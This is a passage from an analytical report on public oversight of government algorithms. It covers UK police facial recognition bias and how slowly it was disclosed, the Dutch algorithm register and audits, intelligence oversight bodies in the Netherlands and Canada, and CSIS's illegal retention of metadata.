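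The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test this trade-off. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (NPL, 2025) describes searches using pictures of 401 volunteers, whom the police had recruited through acting agencies and the police cadets. The database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, in which any candidate returned was a false match.

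With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were present. It did worse when the person was absent, and the table gives the share of those searches that still returned at least one candidate.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: white | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
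| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

Newspapers reported that the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio comes from the row for 0.80, where 1,000 searches would give about 99 false matches for Black women and one for white women. The ratio is uncertain because the figure for white women probably comes from a single false match. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but false matches per 1,000 searches rise to 716 for Black women and 149 for white women. The difference between white people and the other two groups is much too large to be chance.

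A strict threshold creates a different bias. At 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the white volunteers and only 86.9% of the Black volunteers.

A false match harms someone whose custody photograph is on file, usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the picture, because they may become a suspect. The NPL estimated the effect of searching for faces with the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, although they are about 1% of arrests in the figures it used. Their share of false candidates would probably be lower on the real database, which does not hold equal numbers from each group. The NPL also found that whose faces police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

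These percentages don't measure the error rate in actual police work. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV footage. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, have refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office says that at the threshold police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches. Only thresholds of 0.80 or lower reached that rate, so the police threshold is probably in the range where results differ between the groups.

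### A stricter threshold for one month

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025), an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct how the police responded to the results. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches producing a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

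At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 10,500 fewer searches producing a lead. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". Their worry was reasonable, because a blurred CCTV image may score poorly even against the right person, and a missed match can leave a violent offender free. The police also relied on their human checks. According to the council's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches by November 2025.

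The fall from 56% to 14% is a poor measure of what the forces lost, because it counts right and wrong candidates together. On the NPL's good photographs, raising the setting from 0.70 to 0.85 would cut false matches from 32.6% of searches to 0.2%, while the share of right people found would fall only from 99.8% to 97.4%, so most of the lost leads would be wrong. On poor images, the share of right people found would fall further, perhaps much further. The police could have found out what they lost by following up a sample of the leads that the stricter setting removed, but Wilding and Boffey report no such check.

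The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence too. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match, and those people may never learn that a face search was the reason. Pete Fussey, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology was only useful if police accepted its biases.

### Who knew, and when

The Home Office had earlier warnings from its own tests. In 2022, a year after it upgraded the algorithm, the tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The Home Office's written answer to Parliament, *Police* (2026), gives the dates of the later stages.

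| Who | When they learned of the bias |
|---|---|
| Home Office | 2022, from its own tests; March 2024, from the NPL's first results |
| Police chiefs | September 2024 |
| Home Office ministers | October 2024 |
| ICO | Late November 2025 |
| The public | 4 December 2025 |

The day after publication, the ICO complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told", despite her staff's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity".

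The detection lag was about four years, counting from the 2021 upgrade. Very little of that delay came from slow detection, since the Home Office found differences within about a year and had the NPL's first figures by March 2024. The Home Office then had this information for 20 months before the regulator did.

Meanwhile, another overseer, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the software, Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. The inspectors wanted every force to require officers by June to search the database before closing an investigation. The NPL's findings were still unpublished. When they were eventually released, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, suggested that the Home Office consider how to give regulators research on bias promptly.

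### What changed in 2026

The ICO has audited five police forces' use of face recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, as Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, the ICO found compliance worse for searches of stored images than for live cameras in the street.

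The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors published their findings in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of them. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead to follow up before taking action. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database can still be falsely matched.

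These findings weaken the best argument for the lower threshold. The Home Office and the police had defended the software by saying that a trained operator and an investigator check every match. If those checks are uneven, false matches will affect more people, and the software produces more false matches for Black and Asian people.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. In tests described in Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and produced no false matches for any group, at thresholds within a certain range. Police would still have to stay within that range, and in 2024 they abandoned a fairer setting after a month. The department expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026 but now says that forces can start using it in 2027.

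The government also plans a new law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent bias tests for any facial recognition technology that police use, and a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it. Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise, and which safeguards Parliament would put into the law itself rather than a code of practice. On 17 November 2026 he was still waiting for the government to present the bill.

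### Would a register entry have exposed the bias?

It isn't clear that anyone had to publish a record for the face search. The policy requires departments to publish records of the tools they are "currently using". In an earlier parliamentary answer, Home Office's *Police* (2025), the department called itself the provider of the face search and the police forces its users. Read literally, the policy then covers neither, because the Home Office doesn't use the tool and the standard doesn't bind the forces that do. The EU's AI Act avoids this gap by requiring both providers and deployers to register.

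The British register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, does include less consequential face matching. One of its newest entries covers an Amazon product that compares a video from someone on probation with a photograph on file. The American inventory also lists a more consequential tool, Mobile Fortify.

The press and the police inspectorate had discussed the face search openly, so an entry would have added little to public knowledge of its existence. But it might have named the software version, and a specialist could then have asked why the police were using a version from 2020 when US government testers had been measuring demographic differences in such software since 2019.

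The entry would probably have omitted the bias itself. Officials in the department that held the NPL's results for 20 months would have written it, and they could have withheld the threshold as too sensitive, since the Home Office still refuses to disclose it. The month-long change of settings in autumn 2024 would have been unlikely to appear online in time for anyone to notice.

An entry could still have helped indirectly, by prompting someone to request the test results by name. If the Home Office had refused, the requester could have complained to the ICO, which would then have learned of the tests. A duty to send bias tests to the ICO within a month of receiving them would be more reliable. Under such a duty, the ICO would have known about the tests by April 2024, five months before police chiefs had to choose a threshold, without the Home Office having to publish anything.

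## The Dutch algorithm register, the Court of Audit and the intelligence overseers

The Dutch police list their face search in a public register, where they class it as high-risk and state that they have assessed its effect on privacy. British police forces have no duty to publish such an entry, and the Dutch police do so largely by choice, because no national law requires them to register algorithms. Auditors have examined what the register leaves out, but not the intelligence services' systems, which two separate commissions supervise.

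### A register without a legal duty

The government opened its Algorithm Register in 2022. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the responsible state secretary, Van Marum, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, reports that the register grew from 675 algorithms in January to 1,000 by September 2025. The Tweede Kamer had asked whether registration should become compulsory. Van Marum thought it should not, at least for now. Officials who had studied the idea expected a legal duty to slow the work and require a lot of time and money.

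Ministries instead promised to register their high-risk AI systems, as the EU's AI Act defines them, by the end of 2025. National policy set the same deadline for "impactful" algorithms, such as those that have legal consequences for people or help officials classify people. Van Marum also asked the central government's internal audit service to check whether the register's entries are accurate and complete, which nobody is assigned to do under the British transparency standard.

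No law requires agencies to register their algorithms, so there is no statutory exemption for law enforcement. When the government was still planning a law, it wanted such an exemption, arguing that a published model could show criminals how the police were working on a live case. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI Justice Atlas*, police and other law enforcement bodies in practice disclose their algorithms if this doesn't interfere with operations. The agency using the algorithm makes that judgement.

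The Ministry of Defence began an inventory of its algorithms in 2023 and set up an internal register for the results. It also asked the civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, for advice on the risks of publication. By 2025 it had nearly finished looking for high-risk AI and knew of none. But the AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a targeting tool would not count as high-risk however dangerous it was. An internal register mainly helps the ministry keep track of its own systems, unlike the non-public section of the EU database, which regulators can open.

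### What the police publish

In May 2026, the police's page in the Algorithm Register had 15 entries, 13 of them for systems in use. Some are mundane, such as two chatbots and a tool that blanks out windscreens in pictures of vehicles. Others are systems of a kind that police elsewhere do not disclose. CATCH compares the face of an unknown suspect, witness or victim with a criminal justice database, and HAVANK does the same for finger and palm prints. Another tool searches large amounts of surveillance video for moving objects and particular movements.

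One entry in the Dutch register describes a model that ranks millions of messages so that specialist detectives can find those about planned murders and kidnappings. Europol tried to develop models for a similar purpose and resisted releasing documents about its AI. The Dutch entry suggests that a police force can at least disclose that it has such a model, and roughly what it does, without compromising its work.

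The entries are weaker on safeguards. Six of the 15 have an empty impact assessment field, including two of the four systems that the police class as high-risk (the video search and a tool that looks for sextortion cases in police records). The field is also empty for the message-ranking model, which the police put in the lowest category, "other algorithms". An empty field doesn't prove that nobody did an assessment, but a reader who sees it can ask whether anyone did.

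### Nine algorithms and one framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, checks the government's spending and performance and reports to parliament, but does not issue binding orders. In 2021 it drew up basic requirements for algorithms because the government had none, and a year later it tested nine algorithms in use against them. It published the results in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), with an English summary, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

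The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. Ethical questions are part of all four. The auditors scored each algorithm on a dozen main elements, such as monitoring, data bias and access control. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of them.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence agency | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed | |
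| Fines agency | Matches number plates to addresses | Passed | |
| Welfare data exchange | Sends municipalities signals for checks on benefits | Passed | |
| Enterprise agency | Scores applications for Covid business support | Failed | Control of access and changes |
| Benefits agency | Helps assess claims for rent allowance | Failed | Control of access and changes |
| Social insurance bank | Helps assess claims for state pensions | Failed | Control of access and changes |
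| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed | Outsourcing, IT management, no bias checks |
| Identity data agency | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Failed | Outsourcing, no privacy assessment, unknown variables |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No privacy assessment, excess data, no bias checks, IT management |

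The auditors deliberately chose nine algorithms that affect people a great deal and that they thought were most likely to be misused, and they left out pilots and systems no longer in use. The result, three passes out of nine, therefore can't be taken as a pass rate for the Dutch government as a whole. Perhaps more telling, the three that passed were all technically simple, and the only two complex ones, the photo checker and the police system, both failed.

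The photo checker also shows the limits of an audit. A supplier had built and ran it, and the contract said little about how it should work. The agency didn't know which features of a photograph the software used, so the auditors couldn't establish this or whether the software rejected some groups' photographs more often. They could examine the other models and broadly follow how each one worked.

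### The Crime Anticipation System

The police algorithm in the audit was the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which they had used since October 2015. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry explains how it worked. CAS divided a police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres, which makes 64 to a square kilometre. For each square it counted how many incidents of a type of crime had happened in or around it over 12 weeks, and how many known suspects of that type of crime lived nearby. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance that something happens, turned those counts into a probability. In its simplest form:

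probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × incidents + c × suspects))

The model learns the weights a, b and c from past records. With invented weights of −4, 0.5 and 0.2, a square with two recent burglaries and three known suspects gets −4 + 1 + 0.6 = −2.4, or a probability of about 8%. If the police then learn of five more suspects in the neighbourhood, the probability rises to about 20%, even with the same number of burglaries. A map showed the team which squares had a raised risk and when, and staff combined it with other information to advise where to send officers.

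This is why the auditors worried about bias in the data. If the police had checked some neighbourhoods more intensively in the past, their records would contain more about those neighbourhoods, and CAS could direct officers back to them. The police say that CAS relied on reports from citizens, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the count of known suspects also depends on where the police have looked. The auditors found that nobody was checking CAS for bias, but they did not show that it was biased.

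The auditors also found that the police had not done a privacy impact assessment and had collected more data than the system needed, including nationality, which CAS didn't use in its calculations. Like the other five organisations that failed, the police did not know whether only authorised staff could access or change the algorithm and its data.

CAS had been running for six and a half years when the Court of Audit reported that these safeguards were missing. The system was publicly known, and Amnesty International had warned that it might absorb and amplify existing prejudices.

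### What the police did about it

The state secretary at the time asked the ministries whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while they fixed the faults. The organisations' own chief information officers and privacy officers said it was. In their formal reaction to the audit, the police did not accept all of its conclusions. The Algemene Rekenkamer called the reactions of the police and the migration directorate worrying and suggested that the responsible minister tell them to deal with the risks.

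The minister instead took up part of the police's defence. In a reply to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), she pointed out that the auditors had tested CAS against the EU's general data protection law, while a separate Police Data Act governs police records. Under that act, the police had concluded that they didn't need a privacy assessment for CAS. The minister said nobody could predict whether a test against the Police Data Act would have produced a different result.

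That point is fair for the privacy assessment but has little bearing on the rest of the audit. The auditors took their IT management requirements from an international security standard and the government's own baseline, and the reasons to check a predictive model for bias don't depend on which data protection law applies.

The police addressed some of the problems after the audit. An earlier version of the CAS entry, from June 2024, lists a human rights impact assessment, and according to the entry the police reconsidered the risks every year. They also stopped using neighbourhood statistics such as income and household composition after 2022, according to a later justice minister, Van Weel. They dropped the system from 1 December 2025, three and a half years after the audit.

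The newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that the police had done this quietly, and an opposition MP, El Abassi, asked for an explanation. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026), the minister said that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. The police had begun to review the legal, technical and ethical quality of their algorithms about 18 months earlier. CAS did not meet current standards, and repairing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. The minister said the police had received no reports of actual discrimination but accepted that CAS's results might have led to closer surveillance of some neighbourhoods.

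The Court of Audit found the faults, and the police ended the system after their own review. It is hard to say how much the audit contributed to that decision. Van Weel mentions outside concerns as one reason for earlier changes to the algorithm, but he credits the decision to stop to internal quality control.

The word "quietly" is a little unfair, because the register entry had shown the end date and the status "out of use" since 12 December, ten weeks before NRC's article. The register worked as intended here, but apparently very few people were reading it.

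### Counting 433 systems

In 2024 the Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations, chosen for their effect on people and businesses, to list every AI system they were using or had experimented with in the past five years. All of them answered. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) summarises the results in English, and the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) gives them in full.

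The organisations reported 433 systems. They were using 120, were experimenting with 167 and had ended 141, and the status of the other five was unknown. The police were using the most, with 23, followed by the employee insurance agency with ten. Most organisations (88%) were using three or fewer.

Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the Algorithm Register. This makes the gap look larger than it was, because abandoned experiments hardly need entries and the deadline for registering impactful algorithms was still more than a year away. But even if all 22 registered systems had been in use, the register would have covered just 18% of the systems in use.

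The auditors also asked whether organisations had assessed the risks, counting only the 287 systems in use or under trial. Organisations said they had a risk assessment for 132 of them (46%) and none for 81 (28%). They didn't know about the other 74 (26%). That leaves 54% without a demonstrable assessment. Some of these were early experiments, and several organisations planned to assess the risks before putting a system into service. The lack of an assessment is harder to excuse for high-risk systems, a third of which had none.

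The organisations also decided for themselves how risky each system was. They put 155 in the AI Act's lowest category and 30 in the high-risk one. The auditors noted that organisations have a reason to choose a low category, because it spares them the Act's strict requirements. Three organisations had software for comparing fingerprints, and one classed it as minimal risk, another as limited and the third as high. They may have been using it for different purposes, which the Act takes into account. Still, the category affects what an organisation must publish, so an agency that underrates a system can lawfully keep it out of public view.

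The study excluded AI for military, defence and national security purposes, so it leaves out the intelligence services and covers only part of what the Ministry of Defence uses. The auditors also relied on what the organisations told them, without checking whether the lists were correct or complete. Some organisations said they weren't sure whether they were using AI that the Act prohibits. Another worried that suppliers were adding AI to ordinary software without its knowledge. So the true number of systems was probably above 433.

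### What an auditor can see

An audit office can ask about systems that aren't in the register, so the Court of Audit could determine that the register held 5% of the systems reported to it. A reader of the register in 2024 would have seen the 22 entries without knowing what share of the total they were.

An audit can also compare an agency's account of a system with how the agency runs it. No register field would have shown that the police held nationality data that CAS did not use, or that six organisations didn't know who could change their algorithms. At most, a register would have included a line saying that access was limited to authorised staff.

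The first study examined nine algorithms closely, and the second counted 433 without examining any of them. Nobody has published a study that does both for the police. The police told the auditors in 2024 that they were using 23 AI systems, but their register page showed 13 algorithms in use in May 2026. They may have retired some systems, and others may be too sensitive or too trivial to publish. The completeness test that Van Marum requested could explain the difference if the auditors start from the police's own contracts and servers instead of another questionnaire.

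### TIB and CTIVD

The Netherlands has two intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, which took effect in May 2018, divides their supervision between two independent bodies.

The first is TIB, a commission of three members, at least two of whom must have been judges. The AIVD needs the minister's permission to hack a server or intercept communications in bulk, and TIB then reviews whether that permission is lawful. If TIB finds it unlawful, the permission lapses and the operation can't start. France also reviews some intelligence methods in advance, including its detection algorithms.

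The second is CTIVD, which has supervised the services since the early 2000s. It investigates what they have already done, chooses its own subjects and has direct access to their systems. It publishes its reports, with a secret annex where necessary. Under the 2017 Act, ministers may reject the findings and recommendations in these reports, but a separate CTIVD department handles complaints and can issue binding decisions.

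TIB rules on powers, and an algorithm often does not count as one. The Act requires advance permission for some automated analysis of intercepted metadata (who contacted whom, and when), if the aim is to identify people or organisations. Otherwise, the services generally do not need TIB's permission to run automated analysis on data they lawfully hold. They may not act against a person solely because of the result. CTIVD is responsible for checking afterwards whether they respect that limit and whether the analysis is any good.

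### Bulk datasets

CTIVD's best-known investigation concerns stored data rather than AI. In September 2020 it published a report on bulk datasets that the two services had obtained by hacking. A bulk dataset is a large collection of data, mostly about people who are not, and never will be, of interest to the services.

To limit the harm, the 2017 Act requires the services to assess whether data gathered with such powers is relevant to their investigations, and to destroy whatever they have not assessed within a year, or 18 months with an extension. Assessing millions of records is a lot of work, and the services had avoided the deadline by declaring entire datasets relevant. CTIVD considered this unlawful, since most of the data in a bulk dataset is by definition irrelevant, and recommended that the services destroy the datasets.

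The ministers refused, saying the data was too valuable for national security, and issued temporary rules for handling bulk datasets. CTIVD's report was not binding, so the matter could have ended there.

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom then filed a complaint with CTIVD's complaints department. In June 2022 the department decided that the services had kept five bulk datasets unlawfully and had to destroy them. This time the ministers had no right to refuse. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, CTIVD had found the problem by patrol, and the complaint was the fire alarm that got it fixed. The group could hardly have complained about the datasets if CTIVD had kept its findings secret.

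CTIVD detected the problem fairly quickly, reporting it less than two and a half years after the Act took effect, but another 21 months passed before anyone ordered the services to destroy the data. The EDPS had the same difficulty with Europol's unsorted data. The Dutch case applies to AI mainly because analysts train and run models on large datasets, and a service that calls all its data relevant can keep analysing all of it.

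### The temporary act of 2024

The services complained that the 2017 Act was too slow for investigations of foreign hackers, who change servers quickly. A temporary act, in force for four years from July 2024, loosened the rules for investigating countries with offensive cyber programmes. Under it, CTIVD makes some checks during an operation that TIB previously made beforehand. The act also lets the services keep bulk datasets for longer than 18 months if they get renewed permission. Bert Hubert, TIB's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plans for the act.

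In exchange, CTIVD can now order the services to stop an operation under the temporary act, where previously it could only recommend this. The act also allows ministers to appeal against both bodies' decisions to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

The exchange makes some sense for automated analysis. Before an operation, TIB has only the services' description of their plans, and nobody can tell from that how many innocent people a model will flag. CTIVD can watch the results come in, but it has to choose where to look, while TIB sees every request that the law sends to it. CTIVD's binding power is most useful if it has enough technical staff to notice a problem while the operation is still running.

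## Canada's AI register and its national security review agency

Canada published its first AI register in November 2025. It has entries for the border agency and the foreign ministry but seems to contain little about the intelligence services. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is mainly responsible for reviewing their use of AI. It can read almost any secret file in the federal government but can't order an agency to change anything. NSIRA began a review of AI in October 2025. An earlier case, in which the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) spent ten years collecting data about people it wasn't investigating, gives some idea of what a watchdog with such powers can achieve.

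### What the register lists

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in the first version of Canada's AI register. The systems come from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 86% are for the government's own staff, and 44% were still in development.

The Government of Canada (2025) assembled this version of the register from sources it already had, such as impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests, and warns that some entries are incomplete. At the launch, it mentioned only one exclusion, for AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. Security agencies' systems could still be left out without a formal exemption, because a system that had never appeared in those sources was unlikely to reach the register.

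The register includes the Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which has flagged high-risk travellers since 1994, according to BetaKit's *Here are the 400+ ways Canada’s government is currently using AI*. Fuzzy matching finds similar names as well as identical ones, so it can catch someone whose name officials have spelled in two ways, but also a different person with a similar name. The tool uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. It produces ranked matches and security flags, but Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the entry about how officers use them. A flag might be a minor consideration or trigger a mandatory check.

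Other border entries cover a model that scores the risk of low-value courier packages and a test of Israeli software that looks for guns in parcels. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, lists Document Cracker, which monitors documents for mentions of key people and organisations. The Department of National Defence lists systems it built itself.

The register seems much less useful on the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), CSIS and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which collects foreign signals intelligence. In January 2026, the radio station CKOM carried a Canadian Press survey of AI in national security. The reporter described the foreign ministry's tool from the register but relied on spokespeople and agency documents for these three agencies. CSIS was about to try out tools for transcription, translation and document analysis. CSE uses machine learning to detect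 cyberattacks and classify malware, and the RCMP matches faces in images lawfully obtained as evidence. The reporter's choice of sources doesn't prove that the three agencies have no entries in the register. But CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that researchers had included the RCMP in an unofficial database in 2024.

Outsiders may also fail to find a system under the name they know. Das and colleagues found no entry named Chinook, the widely criticized tool that the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications.

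In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promises a second version of the register by the end of 2026, with information on how departments train their models and check them for bias. Drafting was on schedule in June. Scassa accepts that some national security systems may have to be left out of the register, but thinks the public interest favours disclosing police use of face recognition and predictive policing.

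### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets Canada's main rules for government algorithms, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using one, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's possible effects. The department must also publish the results.

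The directive covers more police and border work than its name suggests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, opening an investigation into someone's conduct is an administrative decision. The directive also covers face recognition that picks out people for extra scrutiny, even if an officer makes the final decision.

But the directive doesn't apply to national security systems, which the guide calls a broad category. It also doesn't apply to the armed forces, though it does apply to the Department of National Defence. Systems that a department bought or built before April 2020 are exempt too, unless the department has significantly modified them since, and that exemption alone may cover Fuzzy Search.

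Under the guide, departments should still follow the directive for national security systems, except where a requirement would harm national security. Each department judges that harm for itself, but it must justify an exception for an ordinary system to a government-wide review board. According to the guide, departments can sometimes publish impact assessments even for national security systems, because the questionnaire avoids sensitive information. CSIS says it does such assessments for the AI tools it is considering. A witness who had worked on the directive told MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that national security systems needed additional provisions.

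I wouldn't expect much voluntary compliance, given how poorly departments comply when they have to. Das and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated tools that found published assessments for only 4%. Some of those tools probably predated the directive or fell outside it for other reasons, but 4% is still very low.

### NSIRA and the other overseers

NSIRA began work in 2019, replacing the Security Intelligence Review Committee (SIRC), which reviewed only CSIS. NSIRA can examine national security and intelligence work in any federal department, whereas New Zealand's inspector-general covers two agencies and an American inspector general normally covers one department.

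By law, NSIRA has full and timely access to everything these departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except Cabinet confidences (the records of ministers' collective deliberations). It reports its findings and recommendations to ministers and publishes what it can, but ministers may reject the recommendations.

The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, set up in 2017, consists of MPs and senators with security clearances. It can review the whole framework of laws, policies and spending as well as particular activities. A minister can stop it from reviewing a live operation if the review would harm national security, and the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports. Ministers have no such veto over NSIRA's reviews.

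The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews some decisions before they take effect. When the defence minister authorises CSE to collect foreign intelligence in ways that might otherwise break Canadian law, the authorisation takes effect only if the Commissioner finds the minister's conclusions reasonable. The Commissioner also approves some decisions about the data CSIS may collect and keep. This power to refuse is stronger than any NSIRA has, but it applies only to decisions the law requires the Commissioner to review. An agency generally doesn't need this approval to build a new model for analysing data it already holds lawfully, so only NSIRA would check the model.

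### The AI review

On 27 October 2025, NSIRA's chair, Marie Deschamps, wrote to 13 ministers, including the prime minister, to tell them that the agency was reviewing AI in national security and intelligence (Deschamps, 2025, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). She copied the letter to 22 senior officials, including the heads of CSIS, CSE, the RCMP and the border agency, as well as those of the tax authority and the food inspection agency.

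NSIRA will examine how departments define, use and govern AI in national security work. It wants to set a baseline for later reviews and identify gaps and risks that need more attention. Starting with definitions is sensible because an agency that doesn't call its software AI will leave it off any list of AI systems. Reviewers may also inspect some systems themselves, which the Dutch auditors did not do when they counted 433 systems from questionnaires.

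By June 2026 NSIRA had published no findings, and its page for the review, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still listed it as in progress. *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Secretariat 2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) suggests this is not unusually slow, since the staff work on a review took an average of 16 months in 2024–25, against a target of 12. At that pace the AI review would finish around February 2027, and by then agencies may have replaced some of the tools it examined.

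NSIRA planned for 85 full-time staff in 2026–27, 54 of them working on reviews and complaints. It expects to lose about 12 posts to spending cuts by 2028–29, but is also preparing to take on national security complaints against the border agency.

### CSIS's data analysis centre

In April 2006 CSIS opened its Operational Data Analysis Centre, which looked for links across enormous amounts of data. The court ruling on the centre doesn't describe it as AI, but the case is relevant because CSIS was running new analytical software without properly telling the judges who had allowed it to collect the data.

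CSIS needs a Federal Court warrant to intercept communications. Suppose it tapped a target's phone and the target called a dentist. CSIS would review the call, find nothing related to a threat and destroy the recording. But it fed the "associated data" (information about the call, not what was said) into the centre and kept it indefinitely. The dentist could then turn up in a search years later, during an investigation of somebody else.

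The Federal Court's *Judgment and Reasons* (2016) and The Canadian Press's *A timeline of events in the case of CSIS’s illegal data analysis* (2016) show how much each outsider knew about the analysis.

| When | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | The responsible minister | That the programme existed, in a letter from CSIS |
| 2008 | The public | That the centre analysed data on "subjects of investigation"; nothing about other people |
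| December 2011 | Federal Court | That CSIS kept metadata, in a passing remark that didn't name the centre |
| November 2012 | The Privacy Commissioner's office | What the centre did and what data it held, in a letter from CSIS |
| By 2015 | SIRC | That CSIS was keeping metadata it had collected under warrants |
| January 2016 | Federal Court | That CSIS was keeping third parties' data indefinitely, from SIRC's published report |

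CSIS had planned to present the programme to the Court in 2006, and its documents mentioned the plan until 2008. The Court received no evidence explaining why the references then stopped.

The 2011 remark came at the end of a hearing about other matters, when Justice Simon Noël asked whether CSIS's lawyer had anything to add. The lawyer described some "minor changes" to the wording of warrants. One change required CSIS to destroy only the content of irrelevant communications, and the lawyer mentioned that metadata "is retained no matter what happens to the communication". CSIS later insisted that the lawyer had clearly disclosed the change. The lawyer said nothing false, but presented a major change of practice as better drafting.

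Over six hearings in 2015, Noël asked directly about information on third parties. CSIS's lawyers said the issue was complex and asked for more time. The Court extended their deadline twice, and the letter they sent in December didn't mention the metadata.

By then SIRC had examined CSIS's use of metadata and recommended that CSIS tell the Court about it. CSIS refused, arguing that the judges had no general power to supervise it. SIRC couldn't compel CSIS, but it printed the recommendation and the refusal in its annual report, which the minister tabled in Parliament on 28 January 2016. Noël read the report and the next day ordered CSIS to explain its practices.

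The detection lag was nine years and nine months, counted to the day the Court found out. SIRC learned of the practice sooner, probably eight or nine years after it began. CSIS had designed the programme and knew what it was keeping. It had also consulted the Department of Justice and thought the practice was lawful, according to CSIS's *Federal Court ruling on the retention of associated data* (2016). That explains why nobody reported a breach, but not why CSIS stayed silent when a judge asked about this kind of data.

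### The ruling and the law that followed

In October 2016 Noël ruled that CSIS had kept the associated data illegally. The law allowed it to collect information only "to the extent that it is strictly necessary", and he held that the same limit applied to keeping it. He also found that CSIS had breached its duty of candour, which requires a party that appears before a judge with no opponent to disclose everything relevant, including facts that hurt its case. Another judge had found a breach of this duty in 2013, and Noël asked whether contempt proceedings would be needed to make CSIS take such findings seriously.

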